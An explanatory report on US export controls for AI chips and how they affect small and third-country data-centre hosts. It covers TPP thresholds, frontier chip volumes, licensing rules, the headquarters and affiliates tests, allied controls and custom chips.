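# Export controls on AI chips and access for small and third-country hosts

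## What a country needs to host frontier AI

Export controls on AI chips are laws that govern which countries and companies may receive the processors used for advanced artificial intelligence. The United States has the most far-reaching controls. American firms design most of the leading chips, and the United States claims legal authority over those chips even when a factory in Asia makes them and a foreign dealer resells them. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used that authority mainly to keep the best chips from China. The same rules also apply to many countries that the United States does not treat as rivals.

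A country that wants to become a host state, with a large AI data centre on its territory, may find the land and electricity at home and can borrow the money, but it has to import the chips. How many chips it needs, and whose permission it needs to get them, depend first on the hardware.

### The chips and their supplier

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. It does many thousands of calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. The best-known accelerators are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia. Google and Amazon also design their own, called the TPU and Trainium respectively.

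To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through it, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. Leading developers passed 10^26 arithmetic operations for a single training run in 2025. One Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses as a benchmark, would take about 1,600 years to do that many operations at its theoretical peak speed. A hundred thousand H100s would take about six days at that speed, but some weeks in practice, because no cluster runs at its peak.

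Those chips have to exchange results after every small step of training, and a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Developers therefore put the chips in one building or campus, with very fast links between them. Some now connect several campuses, but a single large site is still the norm. Demand for computing power, or compute, has also risen steeply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by researchers at Georgetown University, the research group Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

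Nvidia controls over 80% of the accelerator market, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG. Part of the reason is that programmers have written AI code for Nvidia's CUDA platform since long before the current boom, and a buyer who switches to another chip may have to rewrite and retest that code. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that lets thousands of chips work together as one machine.

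Nvidia's largest rivals are also American. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. If a host state bought TPUs instead of GPUs, the purchase would still fall under US law. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

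### How the rules measure a chip

US rules need a way to compare chips of different makes, and the one they use is total processing performance (TPP). Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted it in a rewrite of the control entry for AI chips, partly to simplify the calculations. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Manufacturers count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2 and why 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise, so without this factor a chip could look more powerful merely by using less precise numbers.

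Nvidia lists the H100's speed as about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 989.5 MacTOPS. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rules count only the ordinary "dense" speed. BIS's main threshold for a controlled chip is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's.

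A new host would no longer order the H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the newer B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. A B300 performs about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 40,000, and about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 60,000. The rules use a chip's highest TPP.

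| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 | 4 | about 60,000 | 200 |

The last column uses a threshold from the newest US rule, which restricts the computing power that foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the restriction applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million. That is equivalent to a few racks of current hardware, far less than a frontier site has.

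### How many chips count as frontier

The best public evidence on the largest sites comes from Epoch AI, which estimates their power, compute and cost from satellite images and building permits. It defines an AI data centre as a building or group of nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometres of each other, that runs AI hardware under a shared owner or operator. It adds up different chips using the H100-equivalent, which its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one H100.

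In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data centers* page listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest site, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was second, with 1,019,000. The next three, which serve Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, had between 769,000 and 818,000 each. The five sites average 970,000.

One million H100-equivalents at one site is therefore a fair figure for "frontier chip volume" at the end of 2026. At 8 bits a B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the figure corresponds to about 400,000 B300s, with a combined TPP of about 24 billion. (A million actual H100s would have a TPP of about 16 billion. The gap arises because TPP gives the B300 credit for its 4-bit speed.)

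The size of a site is only a proxy for the size of a training run, because owners split their sites between training new models and serving existing ones, and Colossus 2 has at least three corporate users. But Epoch's introduction to its data-centre hub projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. One million H100-equivalents is more than the minimum a developer needs, but fewer than the leading developers are planning towards.

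The figure also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, so a country that had planned then to match it would now have less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest site.

Hosting frontier AI also takes a lot of electricity and money. Four of the five largest sites draw between 0.8 and 0.9 kilowatts of computing load per H100-equivalent. Amazon's site in Indiana, which uses the company's own chips, draws more. At 0.8 to 0.9 kilowatts each, a million H100-equivalents would need 800 to 900 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, bringing the total to roughly a gigawatt or somewhat more, around a tenth of New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the price of one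 chip in the tens of thousands of dollars, so 400,000 of them would cost at least eight billion dollars.

### Where the computing power is

No government publishes a census of AI chips, and the private counts each cover a different part of the world's stock. The newest comes from Epoch AI, which in October 2026 used customs records and production data to estimate where chips have gone. It found that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

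Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so the method can use customs records to detect the chips as they leave. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The report also gives China 18% of the world's chips by number. This is higher than China's 10% share of computing power because China depends more on weaker chips. Customs data can't reliably show where smuggled chips go, since smugglers don't declare the real destination.

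An older dataset, *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), counts machines instead of shipments. It covers an estimated 10–20% of the performance of the world's clusters as of March 2025, with uneven reporting across companies and countries. Using this dataset, Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of cluster performance and China had 15%.

The two sources agree on the American share but differ on the share held outside the two large powers, which is about 10% by the cluster count and about 18% by the import count. The import figure deserves more weight because it is meant to include every chip, while a list of known clusters depends heavily on what owners choose to announce. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at roughly 5% of the world total, mostly in the Nordic countries. Subtracting that from 18% leaves about 13% for the rest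 of the world, including Japan, India, Canada, the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the subtraction mixes two methods.

Few countries host AI accelerators in the public cloud, meaning data centres whose owners rent out computing power to anyone. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a study by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, covered nine providers with about 70% of the world market and found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large interconnected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of these regions had AI accelerators. They lay in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suited to training. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives a similar count of 32 host countries and says that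 more than 150 have no such data centres. The Oxford and Aalto census leaves out private clusters such as Colossus 2, so it measures the spread of AI compute better than the amount.

Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated than their location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The ITU reports that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Location and ownership also differ in the rest of the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain but Swiss territory to only one. It links Vietnamese territory to four positions and Vietnamese companies to one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself.

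Epoch's site records, as of June 2026, show what this looks like in four host states.

| Site | Host state | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 280,000 in April 2026; 490,000 projected for October 2026 | not listed | not listed |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 in May 2026 | Oracle (US) | not listed |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | 250,000 projected for December 2026; 2 million for January 2028 | G42 (UAE) | OpenAI (US) |
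| Sines Data Campus | Portugal | 32,000 in April 2026; 470,000 projected for September 2027 | Nscale (UK) | Microsoft (US) |

Foreign firms own the Indonesian and Portuguese sites. The Emirati site has a local owner, but an American company will use it. The Malaysian campus is the nearest to the frontier today and is projected to have about half of a frontier chip volume in October. Only the Emirati site is on course to pass one million, and Epoch AI expects the record to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch's data are incomplete. In September 2026, its *AI data centers* page put their coverage at 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites.

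### What makes a state small

For the purpose of chip controls, a state is small if it cannot make the leading chips and its market is too small for the supplier to depend on. Malaysia, Portugal, the Emirates and Indonesia meet both conditions, even though Indonesia has more than 280 million people. Taiwan is not small in this sense, because nearly every advanced AI chip passes through its factories. Neither is China, which has its own chips and a market that Nvidia wants to keep.

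The definition is about bargaining power. Suppose a small state orders a full frontier volume, one million H100-equivalents. That may be the largest import in its history, but it is only half of what Broadcom shipped in TPUs alone in one quarter of 2026. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, so if Washington blocks the sale, the manufacturer can probably sell the same chips to someone else, while the host has no comparable supplier to turn to.

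Small states have more influence together than separately. BIS dropped the diffusion rule, a January 2025 plan to license AI chips worldwide, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia could lose Portugal as a customer much more easily than it could lose every customer outside the United States and China.

### Licences and how officials judge them

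An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction: a given item, in a given quantity, to a named recipient for a stated use. BIS issues US licences for commercial goods, including chips, after consulting the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The seller normally applies, so the host government has no formal place in the procedure, however much it has riding on the result. BIS also writes the underlying Export Administration Regulations (EAR), though not always alone. Its announcement of the November 2026 rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US rules have used since late 2026 for artificial intelligence.)

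If a shipment needs a licence, officials judge the application under a set review policy. Under case-by-case review, they weigh facts such as who owns the buyer and how likely the chips are to end up elsewhere, with no stated presumption either way. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they are expected to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, and many sellers do not apply.

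BIS's 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Elsewhere it set a presumption of approval, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and it reserved case-by-case review for certain items. A local firm buying chips for a data centre in a friendly country could therefore expect a licence, while a Chinese group's subsidiary in the same country had much less reason to expect one.

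Even a presumption of approval leaves the host exposed to a change in the rules. BIS has made most of the major changes through interim final rules, which can take effect before it has considered public comments. In 2023 it defended this practice by arguing that a six-month delay to the first controls would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. That is a reasonable argument about China, but the practice means that a host may start building a data centre under one set of rules and receive its chips under another. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, and a few have taken well under one. The rules can change even faster. BIS published the diffusion rule in January 2025 and abandoned it in May. Complex rules can also reduce a host's access to chips. One commenter on the first controls warned that companies unsure of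 their obligations would "over-comply" and turn down lawful sales. BIS disagreed that only a handful of people could understand the rules, but it simplified them.

The main US rules and announcements since 2022 are these:

- 7 October 2022: BIS released its first broad controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- 17 November 2023: The revised chip rule took effect and extended the licence requirement to most of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the EAR's lists of countries under stricter control.
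- 2 October 2024: BIS opened its validated end user programme, which approves trusted recipients in advance, to foreign data centres.
- 2 December 2024: BIS added 140 names to the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign parties, as Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, report, and placed new controls on high-bandwidth memory.
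- 15 January 2025: BIS published the diffusion rule, with most obligations due to start on 15 May.
- 16 January 2025: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for the factories that make and package chips.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
- 12 November 2025: Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a suspension, until 9 November 2026 unless extended, of a rule that had widened end-user controls to affiliates of listed companies.
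- 15 January 2026: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted remote access for Chinese companies, added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded the diffusion rule.

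## How US law follows a chip abroad

Sending an AI server from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia may require a US licence even if the server never enters the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the US government to control the movement of goods under US jurisdiction, even when the people moving them are foreign. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how the chip was made, how powerful it is, where it is going and who owns the buyer.

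### When a chip is subject to the EAR

A chip is "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations) if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. *Part 734* of the regulations, which defines this jurisdiction, covers everything in the United States, including goods in transit, and everything of US origin wherever it is. An accelerator made in Arizona therefore stays under US jurisdiction however many times its owners resell it abroad.

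Goods made outside the United States can come under US jurisdiction because of the US content in them. This usually happens when controlled US content makes up more than 25% of the item's value, or more than 10% if the item is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. A foreign-made $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled US components is therefore exempt if sold to Portugal but not if sold to Iran. For some items, any amount of controlled US content brings them under US jurisdiction.

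The leading AI chips are mostly made in Taiwan, and for them the more important route is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology. The version for advanced computing, section 734.9(h), applies to a chip if it is on BIS's list of advanced computing items and meets either of two conditions about its manufacture:

- The chip is the direct product of certain controlled technology or software, such as the software that engineers use to design chips.
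- A plant outside the United States made the chip, and the plant, or a major component of it, is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software.

A "major component" is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. So a single essential machine can be enough, even if it was also built outside the United States. American companies supply design software and manufacturing equipment to the world's leading chip factories, so an Nvidia chip from Taiwan is likely to meet both conditions.

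Section 734.9(h) applies to chips going anywhere in the world. This worldwide scope comes from the diffusion rule. BIS kept it when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, which Morrison Foerster describes as a major development.

Many chips are subject to the EAR but need no licence for their next sale. Because BIS already has jurisdiction over these chips, it can restrict sales to another country by adding that country to the licence requirement, as it did with Malaysia and four others in November.

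### Which chips are controlled

BIS sorts sensitive goods into numbered entries on the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. The thresholds for processors date from Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the November 2026 rule applies to the same entries. They combine TPP, the measure of total computing power, with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only the area made with modern, non-planar transistors counts.)

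| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | Chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory above a set bandwidth per square millimetre |
| 4A090.a and .b | Computers, assemblies and components containing chips that meet 3A090.a or 3A090.b |

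Without the density test, a manufacturer could divide a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and customers could wire them back together. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so it falls under 3A090.a even though its TPP is below 4,800. The H100 is far over both limits, with a density of about 19. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, and this exempts many gaming cards.

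Some servers are classified under other entries because of features such as encryption. If they also contain a controlled AI chip, BIS marks them with the suffix ".z" so that the chip controls still apply to the whole machine.

The January 2026 rule for China (Federal Register, 2026) uses a different threshold. It allows case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review, but it is still a 3A090.a chip and still needs a licence.

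### Exports, reexports and transfers

US controls apply to three kinds of event. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, so it can happen without the chip moving.

Sellers can't avoid a restriction by routing goods through a less restricted country. If a server only passes through Portugal on its way to Malaysia, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the shipment as a reexport to Malaysia. Shipments into the United States are neither exports nor reexports, as BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) confirmed, so a foreign distributor can sell its stock to an American buyer without a BIS licence.

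BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The November 2026 rule narrows that exemption by controlling the chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies.

### What a seller has to know

Under several of the controls, a sale needs a licence if the seller has "knowledge" that the chips are for a restricted user or use. Part 772 of the EAR defines knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded what they knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

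The EAR list warning signs, or "red flags", that a seller has to resolve before going ahead. For example, a newly formed trading company might order 2,000 accelerators, have no data centre, and refuse to name the final user. Even if the distributor has no proof that the chips are going to China, BIS can treat shipping them without asking further questions as willful avoidance. BIS added eight more red flags in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

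The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now expects companies to do more checking. Under the November 2026 rule, it requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from China, Macau or another embargoed country. Suppliers can give customers a written certificate of an item's status under the foreign direct product rules, but BIS doesn't accept the certificate as a company's only check. BIS can also notify a company directly that a particular item or transaction needs a licence, after which the company would struggle to claim it didn't know.

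Chip factories and packaging companies face an even stricter standard. Since January 2025, they have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips they handle are 3A090.a chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent company is based.

If a licence requirement depends only on the destination, BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the seller knew about the requirement.

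### Where the buyer's parent is based

BIS applies a headquarters test as well as a geographic one. A licence is required for an advanced AI chip going to any company that has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent company does, wherever the buyer itself is located. Without this test, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia, buying the chips there and never shipping them to China.

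The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the corporate group. If a Chinese firm owns a Singaporean holding company that owns a data-centre operator in Portugal, the operator's supplier must obtain a US licence, though the supplier of a locally owned competitor may not need one. For a small host state, a Chinese investor may therefore bring the money for a data centre but, by taking it over, make the chips much harder to get.

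The headquarters test dates from November 2023, but in 2026 officials and lawyers disagreed about whether it had been in force continuously since then. It began as a control on end users in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025 the diffusion rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement in section 742.6. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Companies had to work out whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the older requirement, which was now part of that rule.

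The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the headquarters requirement predated the diffusion rule and still applied. The decision not to enforce covered only the licence requirements for other buyers. On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the same applied to servers containing the chips.

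The guidance came two days after an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began to circulate in Washington. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the memo alleged that the administration had in effect left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. Tech Times also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials were arguing among themselves about whether their policy had created a loophole. BIS maintained that it had enforced the requirement continuously. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring took a middle position, describing the guidance as closing an "ambiguity".

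BIS has the better argument about the written law, since the diffusion rule, including its headquarters requirement, remained in the published regulations until November 2026. But a company could reasonably have read the May 2025 announcement as a promise not to enforce any of the section. BIS made some allowance for this reading. The EAR normally forbid people to use or service goods they know were exported illegally, but the guidance lets bona fide data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice".

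It's unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* repeats an estimate in the hundreds of thousands, but the *South China Morning Post* attributed it to a single unnamed source, which is weak evidence for so large a number. If the estimate is right and the chips were current models, the total could be comparable to a frontier chip volume of about 400,000 B300s. About a year passed between BIS's announcement and its guidance, not the 18 months that Tech Times describes.

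### Affiliates of listed companies

The Entity List differs from the headquarters test because it names particular parties, which can be based in any country. A listed company might try to buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to prevent this with the affiliates rule of September 2025. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. If one listed company owns 30% of a data-centre operator and another owns 20%, the operator is covered. If the operator owns half of a second company, that company is covered too.

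The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS extends the suspension again.

The suspension of the affiliates rule has a limited effect on AI chips, because a Chinese group's foreign subsidiary already needs a licence for them under the headquarters test, whether or not anyone in the group is on the Entity List. The rule would mainly extend the licence requirement to companies outside that test, such as a joint venture that is half-owned by a listed Chinese firm but has its ultimate parent in the host state. It would also cover the less advanced equipment that a data centre buys.

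### One server, two small states

Suppose a Taiwanese company builds a server with eight Nvidia B300s and sells it to a distributor in Portugal. The distributor puts it in a warehouse and later finds a buyer in Malaysia. No American company takes part in either sale. US law would apply as follows under the rules in force since 19 November 2026.

| What happens | How the EAR treat it | Is a US licence necessary? |
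|---|---|---|
| A factory in Taiwan makes the chips | The chips are subject to the EAR under section 734.9(h) | Not for making them |
| The Taiwanese company builds the server | The server falls under 4A090 or a ".z" entry | Not for Taiwan as a destination |
| The company ships the server to Portugal | Reexport | Only if the distributor fails the headquarters test or another restriction on users or uses applies |
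| The distributor sells it to a data centre in Malaysia | Reexport | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets the reporting rules |
| The data centre sells it to another Malaysian company | In-country transfer | Yes, with the same exception |
| The data centre instead uses it to serve a Chinese company | Possible change of end use, and so an in-country transfer | Yes, if the computing power it provides to such companies exceeds the rule's threshold |

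If the distributor already has the Malaysian buyer when it orders the server, and the server only passes through Portugal, the Taiwanese company needs the licence for Malaysia before shipping.

A Portuguese distributor may therefore have to apply for a US licence even if it has never done business with an American company. The EAR apply in addition to local law, so permission from Portugal or Malaysia wouldn't replace the US licence, and a distributor with a US licence would still have to comply with Portuguese or Malaysian rules.

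### The objection to extraterritorial control

Countries normally make law for their own territory and nationals. When the US requires a licence for a sale between a Portuguese distributor and a Malaysian data centre, it is regulating foreign companies outside its territory. The main justification for this in international law is the protective principle, under which a state may regulate foreigners' conduct abroad if that conduct threatens its security.

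Teter's *Out of Control* (2026), a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, argues that parts of the foreign direct product rule now go further than this justification supports. It mainly criticises the rules for certain companies on the Entity List, which can cover ordinary goods that BIS doesn't otherwise consider dangerous. Seagate, a company incorporated in Ireland, made hard drives in Singapore and sold them to Huawei. The drives were not on the control list, but the sales needed a US licence because US technology had gone into the machines that made the drives.

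Teter also argues that if the affiliates rule is essential to national security, it's odd for Washington to have suspended it in return for China easing its restrictions on rare earth exports. Teter adds that the 50% threshold is a poor guide to control, because the rule would cover a company in which fifty listed firms hold 1% each, but not one in which a single listed firm holds 49% and thousands of small shareholders hold the rest.

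The advanced computing rule is easier to defend, as Teter accepts, because it applies to specific products that the United States has identified as security risks. An AI chip, unlike an old laptop, can help train models for cyberattacks or weapons research.

American officials also reply that nobody is entitled to American technology and that those who want it must accept the conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the November rule as a way to promote American technology abroad while preventing misuse of its sensitive parts. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said more bluntly in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

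This reply works well for a data centre that orders Nvidia chips today, knowing the conditions in advance, but less well for a factory owner who bought American machines years ago and now faces new restrictions on what they produce. A host state also can't easily refuse the conditions, since Nvidia and its largest rivals are all American.

A foreign government that thinks the rules are unlawful has no promising way to challenge them. The United States doesn't accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It has also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, so it could stall an adverse ruling by appealing. In US courts, sovereign immunity bars foreign states from suing the US government unless it consents. Companies can bring some claims there, but Teter expects most to fail because American judges tend to defer to the executive on national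 security.

The US government can put pressure on a host state in several ways. In the November rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system.

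## Allied controls and Chinese chips as other sources of supply

If the US refuses a licence for Nvidia chips, a host state can try to buy from companies in US-allied countries, pay a factory to make chips the state has designed, or buy from China. US allies have looser export laws, but their permits don't replace a US licence.

### What the allies control

Dutch and Japanese export controls mainly cover the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading chips. Those machines already needed an export licence before September 2023, when the Dutch government extended the requirement to ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still produce fairly advanced chips. It added two models in 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in 2025. Japan put 23 kinds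 of chipmaking equipment on its control list in July 2023. Japanese exporters can use a simplified procedure for about 40 friendly countries and territories but need individual licences for China.

Neither country's equipment rules directly bind a data-centre host in Malaysia, which doesn't buy lithography machines, but they affect its supply by limiting how many chips Chinese factories can make and therefore sell abroad. The rules are also narrower than US law. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, depends on ASML's machines, but the Netherlands doesn't claim authority over the chips, whereas the United States does under its foreign direct product rule.

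Taiwanese exporters need a permit for "strategic high-tech commodities", a list that largely follows the EU's. In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authority added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, to a separate list of named buyers, and Taiwanese companies now need a permit to sell them controlled goods. These rules affect a third-country host only through its supplier, which has to get the permit. The list of named buyers is easier to avoid than the US headquarters test because it doesn't cover subsidiaries that officials haven't added. Still, a host can't be sure of Taiwanese supply. In September 2025 Taiwan announced that chip exports to South Africa would need a permit, while South Africa was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the plan within days.

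South Korea matters because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Korean law requires licences for goods on international control lists and protects the technology for making advanced memory, but the main restriction on selling HBM to China comes from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) covers even HBM that Korean factories make with American technology.

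Korea also has its own accelerator designers. One of them, Rebellions, advertises a Samsung-made chip with about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, close to an H100. The chip would probably need the same US licence as an Nvidia chip, even if the host bought it without dealing with any American company, because its TPP is about 16,000 and Samsung's factories use American equipment.

The EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, requires a licence for listed items that leave the EU. Most listed goods move freely between member states, so a Portuguese data centre could buy a server from a German dealer without an EU licence. A sale to a Malaysian buyer might need one, because the EU added some advanced computing chips to its list in 2025. The UK has a similar system. In both, the exporter needs the licence, and the buyer is bound only by any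 conditions attached to it. Unlike the US rules, neither system covers every later resale of a chip abroad.

### Ordering a custom chip

When a government or company wants its own accelerator, its engineers or a contractor such as Broadcom design the circuits with specialised software, most of it American. They send the finished design to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. The foundry prints the circuits on silicon wafers. The foundry or a packaging company then cuts up the wafers, mounts the pieces (called dies) next to memory, and tests the result. The whole process takes years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel offer the most advanced manufacturing.

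A custom chip that meets the 3A090.a thresholds needs the same licences as an Nvidia chip, so a designer has a reason to tell the foundry that the chip is weaker than it is. Foundries can't easily check. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in January 2025 that contracts may forbid them to analyse a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The problem had already appeared in 2024, when the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B, years after US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC.

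BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule, which relies on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, both of which are easier to verify. Under the rule, BIS presumes that a logic chip is controlled if it is made with the "16/14 nanometre" process or a finer one, or has non-planar transistors. This covers every modern AI chip, along with many phone and car chips. The presumption does not apply if a vetted designer vouches for the chip, or if a trusted company packages it and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

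The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres reaches the limit of 30 billion. An H100 has about 80 billion, so any chip that could replace it would exceed the limit. Splitting the processor into several dies in one package would not avoid this, because the count covers the whole package.

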